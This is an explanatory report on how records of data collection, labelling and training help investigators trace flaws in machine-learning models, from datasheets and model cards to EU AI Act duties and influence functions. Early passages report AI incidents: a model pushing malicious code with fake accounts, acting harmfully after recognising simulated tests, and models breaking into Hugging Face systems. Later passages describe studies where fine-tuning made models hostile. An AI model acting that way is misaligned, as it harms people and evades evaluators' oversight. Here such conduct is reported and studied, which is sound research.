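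Both investigations depended on records, but these were mostly raw logs and training data that researchers could search for a suspected cause. OpenAI had kept the scored outputs and could see which personality each user had chosen. Its researchers still had to suspect a cause before they knew what to look for, and by then OpenAI had already begun training the next model on the affected data.

### Evidence that only the developer holds

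Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check how the company read the reasoning, but few people have the access needed to check its search of the training data or repeat the additional training. Readers of OpenAI's account likewise depend on the company for the list of rewards it examined and the comparisons it chose to report. Companies also decide which investigations to publish, so readers can't tell from these two cases how often such investigations succeed.

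A developer can only report the failures it finds. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but it missed a set of records containing a fourth. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Its July explanation was also the more comfortable one for a company that sells the model. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting it, but outsiders without access to the model could not have run the experiments that showed it was wrong.

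Independent investigators can challenge a developer's interpretation. METR (2026) used unpublished material to review the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In its original review, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a separate incident with Mythos 5 during a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. The two organisations disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they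 recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's simulations can't easily settle this, since the newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. The September assessment came out before METR could contribute any findings, so its conclusions are based on Anthropic's own work. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR researchers had received the same kind of access to internal systems as employees.

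METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review them in depth. According to The Decoder, it wants these inquiries to establish what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and use produced them. That requires access to the model as well as the logs. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. When METR investigated, it could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. METR could read what that model had written, but it could not edit the record and rerun the model to see whether it would have acted differently.

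## Flaws traced through records of data gathering and labelling

OpenAI and Anthropic could search their own training data and run their models again. A regulator, or a bank that bought its loan model from a supplier, usually has to start with whatever the developer wrote down. The EU's 2019 guidelines assume that such documents can reveal why a decision was wrong. Two failures in American health care are good tests of this assumption because researchers traced one to the choice of label and the other to the choice of hospitals that supplied the data.

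### What to write down at each stage

A useful record of the bank's loan network would cover at least these points. The faults in the last column are invented, but ordinary.

| Stage | What to record | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Whom the data cover, and whom the bank left out | No records of people the bank refused |
| Measurement | Which form, device or software produced each value | One branch's form asked for monthly income, the others for yearly |
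| Labelling | What counts as a default, who decided, how often they disagreed | One branch treated a payment a week late as a default |
| Processing | What staff removed, converted or filled in | Software replaced missing incomes with zero |
| Training and testing | What the model optimises, the settings, the test data, the results for each group | The bank tested the model only on long-standing customers |

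Exclusions from the data are easy to overlook. The bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so its data contain no outcomes for people it refused. If its loan officers used to turn away self-employed applicants without good reason, the network has few examples to learn from that show such applicants repaying.

Records of agreement between labellers also need careful reading, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two clerks separately label the same 100 loans, and each marks 90 as repaid. If they had picked those 90 at random, they would still agree on about 82 loans (0.9 x 0.9 + 0.1 x 0.1 = 0.82). If they actually agree on 90, that is only 8 more than chance, out of a possible 18. A model trained on one clerk's labels may make a wrong decision because it has accurately learned that clerk's mistakes.

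### Datasheets and model cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known form for documenting datasets. The idea comes from electronics, where every component has a sheet describing its operating characteristics and test results. The form's questions range from why a dataset was created to how it is maintained. Among other things, the makers state whether the data are a sample and, if so, how they checked that it was representative, what hardware or software collected the data, and what errors they know of. They also state whether they kept the raw data, which an investigator would need to undo a mistake made in cleaning.

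Gebru and colleagues want dataset makers to read all the questions before collecting anything, and to write the answers themselves instead of generating them automatically, because thinking about the answers may lead them to change their plans. When product teams at two large technology companies tested the questions, they tended to avoid those on law and ethics when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. *Data Cards* (2022), a later template, asks makers to describe the unsuitable uses they know of, since nobody could list every possible use.

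According to Gebru and colleagues, a datasheet may contain enough information to show that data don't measure what they are supposed to measure, although it doesn't prove that they do.

Model cards document the finished model in a similar way. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a document of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. They want developers to break the results down by group, by combinations of groups, and by conditions such as camera type or lighting. An average can hide large differences between groups. A model that is wrong about 50 of 1,000 people has an error rate of 5%, but it could be wrong about 18 of 900 people in one group (2%) and 32 of 100 in another (32%).

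Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a classifier that estimates whether people will find an online comment toxic. It was tested on template sentences with different identity terms inserted. The first version performed badly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth version did much better. Some users had already noticed the problem in the first version. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that routine model cards could have helped the team find it earlier. This is plausible because filling in the card would have required the test.

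The card also notes that toxicity in real comments is often aimed disproportionately at particular groups. This may explain the flaw, because a model trained on such comments could learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse. To confirm this, an investigator would need the training comments, which the card lists as proprietary. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and they also recommend outside audits.

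### Asking labellers for their reasons

A label normally records only an answer. *Task 2*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to have labellers record their reasons too. A labeller would write "this x-ray contains a tumour because…" rather than just "this x-ray contains a tumour". When the model classifies a new X-ray as showing a tumour, staff can look up the most similar training examples and use the labellers' reasons to help explain the decision.

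These notes would help an investigator find labels based on a mistake or on a rule that labellers interpreted differently. They are less reliable for explaining the model's decisions, because they record the labellers' reasons, which may differ from what the model relies on. Suppose a model has learned that X-rays from a particular scanner usually show tumours. The training images most similar to a new X-ray may come from the same scanner, but their notes will describe shadows and edges. A doctor reading those notes would find a sensible medical explanation for a decision that depended on the scanner.

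The ICO's guidance also describes PROV, a standard vocabulary for recording where data came from, what people and software did to them, and who was responsible. An online demonstration applies it to a loan decision. With such a record, a bank can trace a refusal back through its systems to the data used in the decision. But according to the guidance, nobody has yet built explanations of the model itself from these records, so an organisation needs another method to explain the model.

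### A health programme that used cost to measure need

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product of a type that affects millions of people. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score and had more signs of uncontrolled illness.

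The cause was the label, which was the cost of a patient's health care. The health systems used the software's prediction of this cost as a measure of how much care the patient needed. But Black patients have less access to care, so the health care system spends less on them than on White patients who are equally ill.

An invented example shows how this produces the bias. Suppose the health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition a White patient has and $1,500 on each one a Black patient has, and the programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000 a year. A White patient then qualifies with six conditions, but a Black patient needs eight. The model can predict every patient's cost perfectly and still produce this result, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the bias.

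Attribution scores would not have revealed the flaw either, because the error lay in treating cost as need. The scores could show which diagnoses or past bills lowered a patient's predicted cost, and might do so faithfully. A readable model trained on the same label would have had the same flaw. To find it, an investigator needed a record stating that the label was cost, and enough knowledge of American health care to see why that mattered.

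According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

To test whether the label was responsible, Obermeyer and colleagues trained models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the software's manufacturer on a version that combined predictions of cost and health. It reduced the bias by 84%, measured by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than White patients with the same score.

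This is strong evidence, because the patients and their data stayed the same while the label changed. A hospital could use the same comparison to investigate a single decision, by ranking a rejected patient again with a model trained to predict illness and checking whether she would get a place. If she would, the choice of label was probably the reason she was rejected, although a newly trained model can differ from the old one in other ways.

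### A pneumonia model and its hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays and tested them at other hospitals. The basic facts about the data would fit into a short datasheet:

| | Mount Sinai Hospital | National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Indiana University network |
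|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 42,396 | 112,120 | 3,807 |
| Labelled as pneumonia | 34.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Patients | Mostly inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department | Mix not reported | All outpatients |
| Who or what assigned the labels | Software trained on 405 hand-labelled reports | Software with hand-written rules | People who read the reports |

The row of pneumonia rates should worry anyone who plans to combine the Mount Sinai and NIH images. A model could do well by working out which hospital an X-ray came from and ignoring the lungs. An investigator can calculate how well from the datasheet alone:

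```
pneumonia X-rays from Mount Sinai:  14,515 of 15,868   = 91.5%
other X-rays from Mount Sinai:      27,881 of 138,648  = 20.1%

AUC from the hospital alone = 0.5 + (0.915 - 0.201) / 2 = 0.857
```

The calculation ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one and counts ties as half. Zech and colleagues found that this trivial rule had an AUC of 0.861 on the test X-rays. They checked this only after an external review of their analysis, although the numbers they needed were available from the start.

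The network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. Recognizing the hospital doesn't help when every image comes from the same one, so this drop suggests that much of the combined score came from telling the two hospitals apart.

The researchers next trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Heat maps highlighted a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but covering the marker would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

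This shows that the images contain the information, but not that a pneumonia model uses it. To test whether one does, Zech and colleagues changed the data and trained new models. Each dataset had 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals, and 5% of all the patients had pneumonia. The researchers varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from the same two hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
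|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the model did about as well at Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its training data. As the rates moved apart, it seemed to get better at the original hospitals but did no better at Indiana, and apparently did worse. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the gains at the original hospitals are clear. Those gains appeared when the hospital became a better clue to the diagnosis.

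The experiment explains the model's general behaviour better than its decision about one patient. A doctor at Mount Sinai who sees a false alarm can't tell how much the hospital's traces in the image contributed to it. She also can't easily remove those traces and run the model again, because they are nearly everywhere in the image.

A datasheet would also have prompted questions about the labels. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist had explicitly mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites used. Some of the difference in rates may therefore come from the labels rather than the patients.

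Even images from a single hospital can have this problem. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. A network could tell the two departments apart with 100% accuracy, and their pneumonia rates differed (32.8% and 41.1%). The researchers discovered the difference in scanners only by looking through the images by hand. A datasheet that answered Gebru and colleagues' question about hardware would have recorded it.

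### From a suspicion to a test

In both cases, a fact about the data suggested where to look, and an experiment showed whether it mattered. In the goblin inquiry, OpenAI also used its records to find a suspicious reward, but it did not report retraining a model without that reward. A note that hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care would have revealed the problem before anyone trained a model.

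The experiment is necessary because suspicions can be wrong. Zech and colleagues made five comparisons of a model's performance on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data and on images from elsewhere. They found a clear drop in only three, though someone who knew how much the hospitals differed might have expected one every time. In one of the other two, a model trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 at NIH and 0.725 at Indiana, a difference that could easily be chance.

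When the COVID-19 pandemic began, many developers made a mistake similar to the one Zech and colleagues had described. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, points out that for most published models, the X-rays of people without COVID-19 came from a popular collection of images of children aged one to five at a medical centre in Guangzhou. A model that has to tell these images from those of adult COVID-19 patients can succeed by recognising children's chests instead of signs of the disease. A line in a datasheet giving the patients' ages would have been enough to make people suspect this problem.

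DeGrave and colleagues found that their own COVID-19 models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Models trained on data gathered within a single region failed in the same way, although the researchers had expected less trouble from such data. They recommend routinely publishing details of the patients, the hospital systems and the image processing, so that medical experts can predict which differences a model might exploit.

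Correcting the differences people know about may not be enough. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a dataset of lung X-rays. Researchers had removed the large age differences and some traces of image processing, and had cropped the pictures to the lungs. Networks could still use signs of where an image came from to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia. The researchers suggest that severely ill patients may have lain down for the X-ray while others stood, or that COVID-19 wards may have had their own machines. A fuller record could have supported or ruled out either guess.

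### Whether people with documentation find more problems

These cases show what an investigator could have learned from a good record, but not whether ordinary developers notice such things when they have one. In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Karen Boyd gave 23 participants a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while using it to build a model. Eleven also received a datasheet, which they opened and used. They mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others.

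This is encouraging, but the study was small, and people can mention a concern without finding out why a model made a particular mistake. The participants also saw the datasheet before they had a finished model, when a warning is easiest to act on, whereas an investigator usually reads it after something has gone wrong.

Other research measures benefits besides finding flaws. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) presents a tool that prompts data scientists to fill in the sections of a model card as they work, and a laboratory study found that it improved the quality of the documentation. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports that model cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. People may prefer documented models because they find them easier to use or more trustworthy, so the effect on downloads is not evidence that the cards helped anyone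 find a flaw.

### The documents EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will make many of these records compulsory for high-risk systems, such as models that assess people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 10*, an online copy of the Act's rules on data, requires developers to manage the data's origins, labelling, cleaning, gaps and possible biases. They must also address their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". In the health programme, this would have required someone to defend the use of cost as a measure of need.

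The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents of the technical documentation, including datasheets on the training data where relevant, labelling procedures, what the system is designed to optimise for, accuracy for specific groups, and signed and dated test reports. This documentation is for regulators and the bodies that certify products. A refused loan applicant has no general right to read it, although authorities that protect fundamental rights can request it.

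High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, another copy of the legal text, gives a minimum list of entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Those systems must record when they were used, which database they searched, the input that led to a match and who checked the result. For a loan model, the article requires logging of events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system, but it doesn't specify that the log must contain the applicant's data or the model's version, both of which an investigator would need to rerun the decision.

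An amending law delayed the timetable in July 2026. The official text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities.

| Type of system or model | Date from which the duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
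| New general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 for the public summary of training content |

Smaller companies may use a simplified form for the technical documentation. A high-risk system already in use when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that introduces a loan model before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design may therefore never have to produce these records under the Act.

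General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, their developers must document training and testing and show regulators the documents on request. They must also give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Developers of open-source models are exempt from these two duties unless the model poses systemic risks, but all developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training.

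According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must list large public datasets, describe data from private sources and from users, and name the top 10% of the internet domains the developer collected from, or fewer if the developer is a small company. The summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. An investigator could learn from it that a model had trained on a certain website, but not which page shaped an answer or how the model's outputs were scored during training, so even a complete summary would not have led OpenAI to the reward behind the goblins.

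Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively for these summaries and reported the results in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. By 12 January 2026 they had found only five, none from a major developer. The duty to publish them already applied to new models, but the Commission's AI Office could not begin enforcing it until August.

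## Flaws that records leave hidden, and gaps in the records

The EU's summaries of training content are new, but developers have published model cards voluntarily for years. Researchers have audited thousands of these cards, mostly on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share models and datasets. Their audits indicate how often an investigator would find a record. Laboratory experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that even a complete record would sometimes not lead her to the flaw.

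### Model cards with little about the data

*What's documented in AI?* covers 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Fewer than half of them (32,111) had a card, although these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Software searched the cards for the usual sections:

| Section | Filled in, all cards | Filled in, top 100 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
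| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Many of the training sections counted in the first row list only technical settings. Only 32.7% of the training sections discussed the training data, which is about 24% of the cards and 10% of all the models. About 30% of the limitations sections, or roughly 5% of the cards, mentioned a known weakness in the data. These counts are approximate because software sorted the text by keyword and topic.

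Some sections have a heading but no content. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports that 30.2% of the training-data sections in a sample of 378 cards were empty. Information about testing may have become easier to find since then. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of 100 cards, but the sample is small and the categories differ from those in the older study.

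A Hugging Face employee spent about 40 minutes each writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Presumably this employee had not built the models and could include only what was already public. A card can therefore have every section filled in and still lack what only the developer knows, such as that one bank branch counted late payments as defaults.

Even the name of the dataset is often missing. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training data in the site's standard fields. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) covers 152,246 models, including those that at least one user had "liked" and the models they were built from. Of these, 26% named a dataset or descended from a model that did. The researchers found 12,514 different dataset names, but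 nearly a fifth had no match on the site.

Because most people use a small number of popular models, which might be better documented, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) counted downloads instead of models in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. The share of downloads that went to models whose developers disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% by 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable models with public weights and found that none came with the data description that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. It also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, so full release is possible.

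### Licences lost in copying

Licences are a good test of record-keeping because they are short, standard and legally important, though they rarely help to explain a model's mistake. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets that developers use to fine-tune language models. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% had no stated licence. The researchers cut that share to 30% by checking the original papers and repositories. So for more than half of the datasets without a stated licence, the information existed but was missing from the hosting sites. Of the Hugging Face licences they analysed, 66% were in a different category from the one the dataset's creator had chosen, often a more permissive one.

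Jewitt and colleagues also found that 96.5% of datasets labelled with the most common permissive licences lacked the licence text. Of the models trained on datasets that had both the text and a copyright notice, only 28% kept the notice. If developers lose a one-line notice this often when they reuse data, they probably lose notes on who labelled what at least as often.

### Records that companies keep to themselves

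An audit of public pages can't show whether a missing record was never made or the company keeps it private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The companies averaged 31% on how they acquired their training data and 15% on the data's properties, such as size and languages. Eight scored zero on data properties.

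OpenAI and Anthropic were among those eight. Yet both searched their training data closely when they investigated the goblins and Claude Mythos 5, so they hold far more information than they publish. When the researchers asked companies to submit reports for the previous edition of the index, in 2024, the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 questions. They presumably had much of that information already.

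The average total score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe this as a decline in transparency, but they also replaced 55 of the 100 questions, made others stricter and left only nine unchanged, so much of the fall could come from a harder test. Other evidence of a decline doesn't depend on the questions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training, which it had published a year earlier. IBM, however, scored 95 overall and got full marks on data.

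A regulator or court can demand unpublished records, but not records that were never made. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that the most important omission is why developers chose their data. Teams usually improvise when they build datasets, then describe the process as a tidy sequence of steps. OpenAI's disclosure under a California law in force since January 2026 lists public internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data, and data from human labellers and users. That description would fit almost any chatbot, and it doesn't explain how the company's web crawler decides which pages to collect. Research on crawlers has found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sources.

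Orr's article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how often developers fail to write their reasons down. Some of the vagueness is deliberate, since copyright lawsuits give companies a motive to disclose little. The forms also cause part of it. Königstorfer (2024), in *A comprehensive review of techniques for documenting artificial intelligence*, reviewed 38 papers and judged that current guidelines fall short of what regulators and practitioners expect. For text, images and sound, documentation often relies on facts about the data, such as the speakers' demographics, because the content is harder to summarise.

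### Wrong labels in well-known test sets

Even if a developer publishes everything, including a full account of how people labelled the data, some of the labels will still be wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong, on average, across ten datasets that researchers commonly use to test models.

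| Dataset | What a label describes | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digit | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Object in a small photograph | 0.54% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 2.9% |
| ImageNet (validation set) | Object in a photograph | 5.8% |
| QuickDraw | Subject of a quick sketch | 10.1% |

To find the errors, the researchers had a model predict the label of each example without having trained on that example. They flagged the examples whose given labels conflicted most strongly with the model's predictions. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged example, or each one in a random sample for the two largest datasets. If fewer than three agreed with the original label, the researchers counted it as an error. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. Nobody checked the unflagged examples, so the true error rates are probably higher.

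Error rates found later in tests for language models are no lower. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, contained an error. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test that specialists wrote to be extremely difficult.

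In that last case, the documented procedure did not require reviewers to verify an answer's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes. A careful reader could have guessed from this that some errors would remain, but not which answers were wrong. Records of individual judgements would be more useful. If the developers of a photograph dataset kept every labeller's vote, an investigator could start with the labels that won by three votes to two, though she would still miss any mistake that all the labellers shared.

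Wrong labels can also spoil the test results that go into a model card. Suppose 60 of 1,000 test images have the wrong label, and two models produce these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the label on the 940 correctly labelled images | 900 | 910 |
| Matches the wrong label on the other 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Gives the true answer on those 60 | 10 | 40 |
| Accuracy in the model card | 94% | 92% |
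| Real accuracy | 91% | 95% |

Model A looks better because it has learned the labellers' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models tend to reproduce systematic label errors more than smaller ones do. Correcting the errors in ImageNet did not change how the models ranked. But by their calculation, the small model ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled images were six percentage points higher.

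### Training data that look harmless

An investigator could in principle find a wrong label by looking at the mislabeled example. But some experiments have produced flawed models from data in which no single example appears to contain the flaw.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls, had it write thousands of lists of numbers, and filtered out everything except the numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model, which had never received the instruction, on these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. The researchers also tried this with a model that had become hostile to people, and they removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The copy trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful or hostile answers to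 nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for copies trained on an ordinary model's numbers.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. It outputs the number a + b, and its preference for owls has strength a. Both weights start at 1.

```
                          a     b     number   owls
original model            1     1     2        1
teacher, made to
love owls                 2     1     3        2
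student, trained to
match the number 3        1.5   1.5   3        1.5
```

The student was trained only on the teacher's number. To match it, gradient descent raised both weights equally, and one of them also controls the fondness for owls. In a different model, fondness for owls might be 2 - a, and the same training would lower it. This fits the experiments, in which the effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the two start from the same weights, a single, small enough step of training the student to imitate the teacher never moves it away from the teacher, whatever the training examples are about.

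A record could help here if it named the model that generated the numbers and included that model's instructions. An investigator who had only the data would probably miss the trait. Cloud and colleagues inspected the lists by hand and asked other language models to classify them, but neither method reliably revealed it.

Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which requests for code were answered with insecure code and no mention of the problem. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the model then behaved badly on unrelated subjects. On a selected set of open questions, about 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. A reader of the datasheet would expect the model to write insecure code, but wouldn't expect it to become hostile to people.

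In a control experiment, the insecure code stayed the same, but the users asked for it, saying they needed it for a computer security class. The model trained on that version did not become hostile. A datasheet entry such as "6,000 programs with security flaws" would fit both datasets, so it can't explain why only one produced a hostile model.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a small research model misaligned. They ran a deliberate stress test with many attempts, so the result doesn't indicate how often this would happen by accident.

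### From ingredients to a model

A datasheet lists the inputs to training and the procedure, but leaves out several things that happen during training. The flaw is in the weights that training produces.

The effect of an example depends on what the model has already learned. The single repaid loan that raised the loan network's cut-off would have changed nothing if the network had already given that borrower the target score.

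Training examples also change the same weights, so training on numbers can change a model's output about owls, and training on code can change its output about people. Two sets of examples may be unremarkable separately but misleading together, as the X-rays from the two hospitals were in the pneumonia study. A datasheet could reveal that problem because the problem involved only two disease rates, but nobody could check every combination of features in billions of texts.

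Chance matters too. A model might have only one weight, an estimated risk of default. The estimate starts at 50% and moves halfway towards each training label, where a default counts as 100% and a repaid loan as 0%.

| Order of the two records | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Default, then repaid | 75% | 37.5% |
| Repaid, then default | 25% | 62.5% |

If the bank refuses anyone with a risk above 50%, the order of the records determines the outcome. Real training takes much smaller steps and uses far more data, which weakens the effect of the order but doesn't remove it. The developer could log the order and the random starting weights, then repeat the run and get the same flawed model. That would confirm how the model was trained, but it wouldn't identify which part of the training caused the flaw.

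### Influence functions

An investigator who has the training data and the finished model can work backwards from a wrong decision, rather than having to predict what the model will learn from the data. Methods for doing this are called training-data attribution. The obvious one is to remove an example, retrain the model and see whether the decision changes. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

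The calculation is easiest to follow with a model that has one weight. A bank has records of ten self-employed borrowers, three of them labelled as defaults, and the model learns their average, a risk of 30%. The bank refuses anyone above 25%. A new self-employed applicant is refused, and she suspects that one of the three defaults is a clerical error. The influence formula is:

```
change in output if one record is removed
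    = (1/n) x (slope of output) x (1/curvature) x (slope of record's loss)
```

Here n is the number of records. The slope of the output is how much the decision's score changes per unit change in the weight, which is 1 because the weight is the score. The curvature is how sharply the average loss over all the records rises as the weight moves away from its best value. The last term is how much this record's loss changes per unit change in the weight. If the loss is half the squared error, the curvature is also 1, and the last term for a record labelled as a default is 0.3 - 1 = -0.7.

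The estimated change is therefore -0.07, which would bring the risk down to 23% and get the applicant her loan. Retraining on the remaining nine records gives 2/9, or 22%, so the estimate is close. But all three defaults have the same influence, and two of them are correct. The investigator can use the formula to find which records mattered, but to check whether they are right she would need documentation, such as who entered each label and from what evidence.

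For a model with many weights, the curvature is a table with one row and one column for every weight. With 7 billion weights, the table has 49 quintillion entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it as the formula requires. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the standard shortcut, K-FAC, which treats each layer separately and replaces its table with two small ones. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this cuts the entries from 256 trillion to 32 million. Grosse and colleagues (2023) used a refinement of the method to compute influences in language models with up to 52 billion weights. They still had to narrow the search in advance, partly by picking documents that shared words with the output. That selection would miss anything like the owl numbers.

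Accuracy is harder to establish. According to the survey, the original formula performs poorly on neural networks because it assumes that training has reached the exact minimum of the loss, which rarely happens. A newer version estimates how the weights would shift if one example counted slightly more while the model's other predictions stayed nearly the same. It estimates this shift well, but the shift is a small adjustment to the finished model, and an investigator usually wants to know what a model trained without the example would have done.

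Other methods come closer to answering that question but need more resources. To build "datamodels", researchers train many copies of a model on random parts of the data and use regression to estimate each example's effect on an output. A method called TRAK gives results of similar quality with only a few trained models. TracIn instead uses the original training run, adding up how much each example improved or worsened the result at several points. In the single training step on the loan network, it would attribute the drop in that borrower's squared loss to the repaid loan. TracIn needs copies of the model from different stages of training. Developers would have to save these during training, since a datasheet doesn't contain them.

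### Matching outputs to training text

For language models, a method that takes much less computation is to search the training data for the model's own words. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for models whose training data are public. It finds the longest stretches of a reply that also occur word for word in the training text. In the survey's example, a reply about the singer Celine Dion contains the phrase "Born on March 30, 1968, in", and OLMoTrace links such phrases to documents that contain them.

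The search is fast because it uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. To look up a phrase, the software goes to the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase comes earlier or later, and discards the half that can't contain it. Repeating this about 40 times is enough to search a trillion positions. The institute reports that results appear within a few seconds.

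In a simple case, such as a chatbot giving a wrong date of birth in a sentence that appears on one unreliable website, a match can point to a likely source. It isn't proof, because the model may have learned the date from other pages that worded it differently. The survey classes OLMoTrace as a tool for finding text that a model may have memorised and notes that matches don't explain how a model combines sources in a translation, a poem or an argument. Matches would be useless for a loan refusal, where the whole output is a single word, and for the student model that came to prefer owls, whose training data never mentioned them.

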